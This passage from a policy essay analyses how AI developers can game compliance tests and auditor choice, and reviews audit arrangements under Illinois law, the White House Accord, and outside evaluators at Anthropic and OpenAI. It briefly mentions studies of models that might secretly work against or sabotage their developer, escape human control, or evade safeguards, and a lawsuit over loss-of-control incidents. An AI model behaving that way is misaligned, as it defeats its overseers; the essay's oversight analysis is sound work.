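| A or B at random, half the time each | 75% | 75% | Passes |

The developer has met the requirement without improving either model. Whether this is gaming depends on the rule's purpose. The mixture achieves a decent average for both groups, but it defeats a rule meant to keep badly biased models off the market, because every request still goes to a badly biased model.

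The mixture causes trouble for the regulator in either case. In the scheme that Singh and colleagues study, a developer pays a fee to enter the market, and its test results determine how much it may earn, up to a cap. Ideally, every developer that fails the requirement would expect a loss and stay out, while every developer that meets it would expect a profit and enter.

No such scheme exists for the rule in the example. Suppose the fee is $10 million and the mixture can expect to earn $12 million. Half its results come from model A and half from model B, so its expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn under the same licence. At least one of them would therefore expect to earn at least $12 million, enough to cover the fee, even though it fails the requirement. The regulator therefore has to either admit a failing model or exclude a service that passes.

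Singh and colleagues prove that the ideal outcome is possible exactly when any mixture of failing results also fails. (The failing results must also include their own boundary, which is a technical condition.) For a rule that compares a score *r* with a threshold, this means that a mixture must never score higher than the better of its parts:

*r(mixture) ≤ max(r(A), r(B))*

Accuracy for the worst-served group breaks this condition, since A and B each score 60% and the mixture scores 75%. Average accuracy satisfies it, because the mixture's score is the average of A's and B's scores, which can't exceed the higher of the two. With equal weight on each group, A, B and the mixture all score 75%, so switching randomly between A and B doesn't raise the score.

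However, the average gives less protection. If the rule requires an average above 80%, a model passes with 100% accuracy for one group and 62% for the other. A regulator could give the second group more weight, but would have to know in advance which group needs the protection.

Alternatively, the regulator could keep the original rule and also fail every result that a mixture of failing models could produce. In the example, one failing model could reach 100% for the first group and 70% for the second, and another could do the reverse. Mixing them gives any combination in between, including 85% for both groups. A single model that served both groups equally would therefore need more than 85% to pass, instead of more than 70%, because its results would look the same as the mixture's.

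Checklists have the same problem. Each group's accuracy is a safe measure by itself, but a developer can game a rule that requires both. Singh and colleagues find that combining requirements typically creates this problem, even if a developer couldn't game any of them alone. This matters for a regulator that sets separate limits on, say, privacy failures and dangerous answers from one service, but less for duties such as reporting incidents and protecting weights, where a developer has nothing to mix.

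Their work also shows how reliable a test has to be. Suppose a test costs $1 million to take, a licence is worth $50 million, and a failing model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. An attempt then brings in $2.5 million on average, more than the fee, so developers with failing models will try. To deter them, the chance of a lucky pass must be no more than the fee divided by the value of the licence, which is 2% here. For a licence worth $1 billion, the limit would be 0.1%, far stricter than the 5% that researchers commonly accept.

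In one experiment, Singh and colleagues defined three forbidden patterns of results and a developer that mixed them equally. The developer got a licence from a regulator that checked against each pattern separately, but not from one that also checked against mixtures.

Another experiment used bird photographs, with 95% of the waterbirds in the training set shown against water. An ordinary model often relied on the background, while a second model was trained to rely on it less. With an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the second model's licence reached the cap, and the ordinary model never earned back its fee. But the regulator had built its definition of failure from the ordinary model, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the method would catch an unfamiliar model.

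The third experiment shows how an imperfect measure can exclude honest developers. The rule allowed a gap of less than 0.6 between two groups' outcomes, but the regulator's estimate tended to overstate the gap. Developers with a true gap of 0.5 could stay out of the market even though they complied.

Singh and colleagues assume that developers calculate their expected profit and act on it, but acknowledge that real ones may be more cautious, make mistakes or coordinate. They also warn that making developers prove compliance could raise costs and favour large companies. The full scheme ties a developer's permitted revenue to test results, which no AI law now in force does. The condition on mixtures is easier to use because a regulator can check a proposed measure against it before writing the rule.

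### Features a rule could have

A regulator could publish the abilities it tests and how it scores them, but keep the tasks private and draw them only after the developer has submitted a final version of the model. It would also add tasks when incidents revealed something the test had missed. This would make it harder to prepare a model for one narrow test, as Meta did when it tuned a version of Llama 4 for voters. In the simulation of regular reports, keeping audit dates secret likewise made audits harder to prepare for.

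An outcome check could apply when a model's behaviour contradicts its test results. If a developer reported that a model was below a capability threshold, and the model later did something the threshold describes, the developer would have to retest it and apply the stronger safeguards in the meantime. Developers would then gain less from a low score, because it might not last. As with incident reports, the rule should apply even when the behaviour injures nobody.

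A rule could deal with services that mix several models by requiring each model to pass separately. This is simpler than changing the measure, but the regulator would need to know which models the service uses. A regulator that can see only the outputs should prefer averages or accept a stricter threshold.

Unpredictable tests have a serious drawback for developers because they are harder to plan for. In the earlier invented example, a model that scores 50 or more faces a 60-day delay. If the model can solve 52% of all the tasks the regulator might use, it would score below 50 on a random draw of 100 tasks about 31% of the time and avoid safeguards it needs. A safer model that can solve 48% would reach 50 about 38% of the time, and its developer would lose $60 million in sales because of an unlucky draw. With a fixed, published test, either developer could find out its score months earlier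 and plan the launch around it.

Drawing 1,000 tasks would cut the first figure to about 10%, but it would also reveal ten times as many tasks.

Unpredictable tests are also harder to contest. A developer that loses $60 million will want to check whether the questions were fair and the answers correct, which requires seeing them. He suggests using chance only to decide which firms get closer attention, so that it never changes what the law requires. An outcome check should normally lead to a review or more audits instead of an automatic penalty, and the firm should receive notice, reasons and a way to appeal. For a private AI test, a fair appeal would probably mean showing the developer the disputed tasks. The regulator would then have to replace them, so it could offer generous appeal rights only if it could write new tasks quickly.

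## Outside auditors and shared standards

Secret tests and outcome checks work only if someone other than the developer runs them. Most of those preparing to run them for advanced AI are private auditors and nonprofit evaluators, and in each of the main arrangements so far, the developer chooses its own evaluators. How much they find and report depends on who pays them, what they may see and who can cut material from their reports.

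### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer must "retain" the auditor, so the developer picks the auditor and presumably pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Mondaq. This rule stops an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it can't cover the audit fee, so the auditor may still want the developer to hire it again the next year.

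The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework. This is useful because an auditor can confirm whether the company ran the promised tests on the promised version before launch. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders couldn't examine the internal opinion that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but an auditor probably could have. However, the auditor can only hold the developer to what the framework says. Mondaq reports that OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, and designed it to fit all three states' laws. Where that document promises measures "as appropriate", an auditor will have trouble showing that OpenAI failed to take one.

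Cooley (2026) describes the law as a move from asking companies to document their risk management to asking them to show that it works, and compares it to the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. The law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, but there are hardly any for catastrophic AI risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

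Lawmakers moved the audits from 2027 to 2028, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* presents as a chance to build the necessary expertise. Other amendments clarified who may be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Those amendments responded to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state emergency agency, among others, according to My Rewind 93.5, a local news outlet. A developer that helps define its future auditor's job has an obvious interest in the result, but any workable law would have to settle those points.

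Sources differ on how much the public will see. Mondaq reports that the developer publishes a "high-level summary" within 30 days and gives officials the report if they ask. Carahsoft, a government technology vendor, describes a stronger rule, under which the developer also publishes a redacted report and sends it to the state. If Mondaq is right, the public will depend on the developer's summary of its own audit.

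California and New York don't require audits, so an Illinois audit can't satisfy an equivalent duty there. But a developer that uses one framework in all three states makes the same promises in each. An auditor who finds a breach under Illinois law may well have found one under California law too, which makes a lenient auditor more valuable to the developer.

### The White House Accord's deadlines

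The six companies that signed the accord must move sooner. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By that date, they also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, CNA reports.

This order is odd because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will check. An experienced auditor could help write better standards, but a company could also choose its auditor and then adopt standards that this auditor is sure to find satisfactory.

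The accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, and it leaves the companies to meet regularly and develop standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also accepts an "auditor or evaluator", though the two do different jobs. An evaluator might test one model for one danger, while an auditor would check whether the company's controls work in general. A signatory could meet the December deadline by hiring only an evaluator.

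### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic has given outsiders the most access. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

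Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on the company financially.

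A separate METR study of Anthropic, which began before the embedded programme, shows how much redaction can matter even with good access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as METR discloses at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

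METR's estimate is relevant to a requirement that Anthropic judges for itself. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, a model counts as "highly capable" and triggers extra duties if the speed of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible main cause. The estimate is close to that threshold, though the policy may use a different baseline, and the public can't see most of the evidence that would show whether Anthropic has reached it.

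Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a legitimate safety argument, but both reasons justify withholding the same information, so outsiders can't tell which one led to a given redaction.

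METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

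### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
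| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; the two have yet to agree the scope of a broader study of monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

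Staff interviews are the most contested part. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance may approach the assessors, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such arrangements yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

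These limits could come from ordinary caution. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI that same week over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. A company in litigation tends to watch what its staff tell outsiders. But the assessors need candid staff to learn what the documents leave out. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside safety collaborators, argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Their dismissals, justified or not, give their former colleagues a reason to keep quiet.

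OpenAI links the programme to its promises under the accord. The programme may satisfy the accord's loose wording, but thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The Illinois audit will require that check, so OpenAI can't just submit these reports in 2028.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. A firm that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a lot to lose from a harsh report, though Goodfire's refusal is also some evidence of its independence.

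### How a developer can game its choice of auditor

A developer can get a favourable audit without bribery by choosing among honest auditors. Suppose ten qualified auditors would each judge a borderline developer honestly, and three would pass it. If the developer asks all ten for a provisional view before hiring, it can find one of the three. If someone else assigned the auditor at random, the developer would pass 30% of the time, and if two randomly assigned auditors both had to pass it, it would pass about 7% of the time (3/10 × 2/9). Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities could shop for credit ratings in much the same way, by asking several agencies for a provisional view and hiring the most generous.

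Auditors can also soften their findings to stay on good terms with the companies they audit. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes this unusually openly. METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, so readers can't know whether a fifth took part and left. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected such decisions.

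The same pressure affected the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They acknowledged worrying about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

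Environmental audits in India provide the best-known experimental evidence on how to reduce this kind of pressure. In Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

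Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants that polluted most. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone.

Random assignment of auditors and repeat measurements would be harder to apply to AI developers. An estimate of the chance that a model will sabotage its developer cannot be checked by taking a second reading, as a chimney measurement can. Few organisations are qualified to do the audits, and they specialise, so random assignment might send a biosecurity group to study training runs. Rotating auditors among competitors would also add to the fear of leaks that already led Anthropic to withhold its architecture.

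Central payment looks more practical. Illinois will charge large developers proportional fees to cover the cost of administering its law, and the legislature could extend those fees to pay for auditors the state selects. METR's case suggests this wouldn't be enough. METR has philanthropic backing, with about $71 million in commitments raised in six months, and took no money from Anthropic for its November study. It still depends on companies for access, so a legal right of access might do more for its independence than a different source of money. In Illinois, auditors will have a legal basis for access, but a developer can still replace its auditor the following year.

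### Recognition clauses

A developer that faces several audits and reports will ask whether one can count for all of them. A *recognition clause* allows this by treating compliance with one regime as compliance with another.

SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal standard in place of California's, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for these reports are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated standard. Meeting that standard satisfies California's reporting duty, and failing to meet it violates SB 53. The clause does not cover frameworks or the reports that accompany new models. Congress has not passed a law that California could designate, but the proposed FRONTIER Act, which defines incidents more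 broadly, would be a natural candidate.

In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI asked Governor Gavin Newsom to have California treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The request had a sensible basis, since the Code is more detailed than SB 53 and its definition of a serious incident fits the Hugging Face breach better. But a developer can sign the Code without following it. Californians would also have lost some public disclosure, because signatories give their full Model Reports to the AI Office and publish only a summary, and only when necessary. California did not adopt the proposal.

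The wording of such a clause matters a great deal. Say two regimes demand levels *r_A* and *r_B* of the same thing, such as speed in reporting. A developer subject to both has to deliver the higher level:

*max(r_A, r_B)*

If each regime accepts compliance with the other, the developer only has to deliver the lower one:

*min(r_A, r_B)*

New York will allow 72 hours to report an incident, and California allows 15 days. If New York recognised California's rule without conditions, the 15-day deadline would apply in both states. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by accepting only federal standards that are equivalent to its own or stricter, but someone still has to decide what counts as equivalent when one rule has a shorter deadline and the other defines incidents more broadly.

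### One standard or several

The three state laws already come close to a shared standard, and Mondaq advises developers to build a single compliance programme for all of them. If every regime defined an incident in the same way, regulators could compare reports, and a developer couldn't cite whichever definition gave it the fewest incidents that year. A shared standard would also reduce duplicate work. Saving evaluators' time matters more here than saving developers money, since most of these duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. METR has six people at Anthropic, and if every regime required its own assessment of the same model, the few competent evaluators would spend their time repeating one another's work.

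The case against a single standard is that developers would direct all their effort at one measure, as banks did with the capital rule that constrained them most. Any mistake in the measure would then go uncorrected. Suppose one evaluator's tests miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. Two evaluators whose tests fail independently would both miss it 4% of the time, while two that run the same test would both miss it nearly 20% of the time. Adding evaluators achieves little if they use the same test, or if they study different things, as OpenAI's four assessors largely do.

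A single standard also gives developers one place to lobby. The accord's signatories will write their own shared standards, so they won't have to persuade any outsider. When New York aligned its law with California's, it dropped the clause on distilled models, though there is no good evidence that developers asked for this specifically. Illinois, by contrast, added an audit duty that supporters had failed to get into either of the other laws, which it couldn't have done if the first state's text had bound the rest. But the Illinois law also reserves AI regulation to the state and bars local rules, Davis Wright Tremaine reports, which prevents further experiments within Illinois.

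Shared definitions, deadlines and report formats would remove most of the opportunities for developers to pick a favourable reading. They would reduce independence only slightly, because nobody learns whether a model is dangerous from the format of a report. But tests and auditors are better kept separate, for the reason in the example above. Separate evaluators will sometimes disagree, and a developer will cite the more favourable result, so each evaluator would have to publish its result whatever it was.

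*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and his co-writers, calls on California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. It treats the state's law more as a source of evidence for later rules than as a finished standard. One of the writers works at Transluce, another has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, all organisations that would do or undergo this work. The advice is still sound while evaluation methods are so unsettled. It also fits Cotra's view that researchers can't develop safety standards from judgements whose evidence stays hidden. The redactions at Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore a problem for whoever writes the next standard as well as for readers of the current reports.
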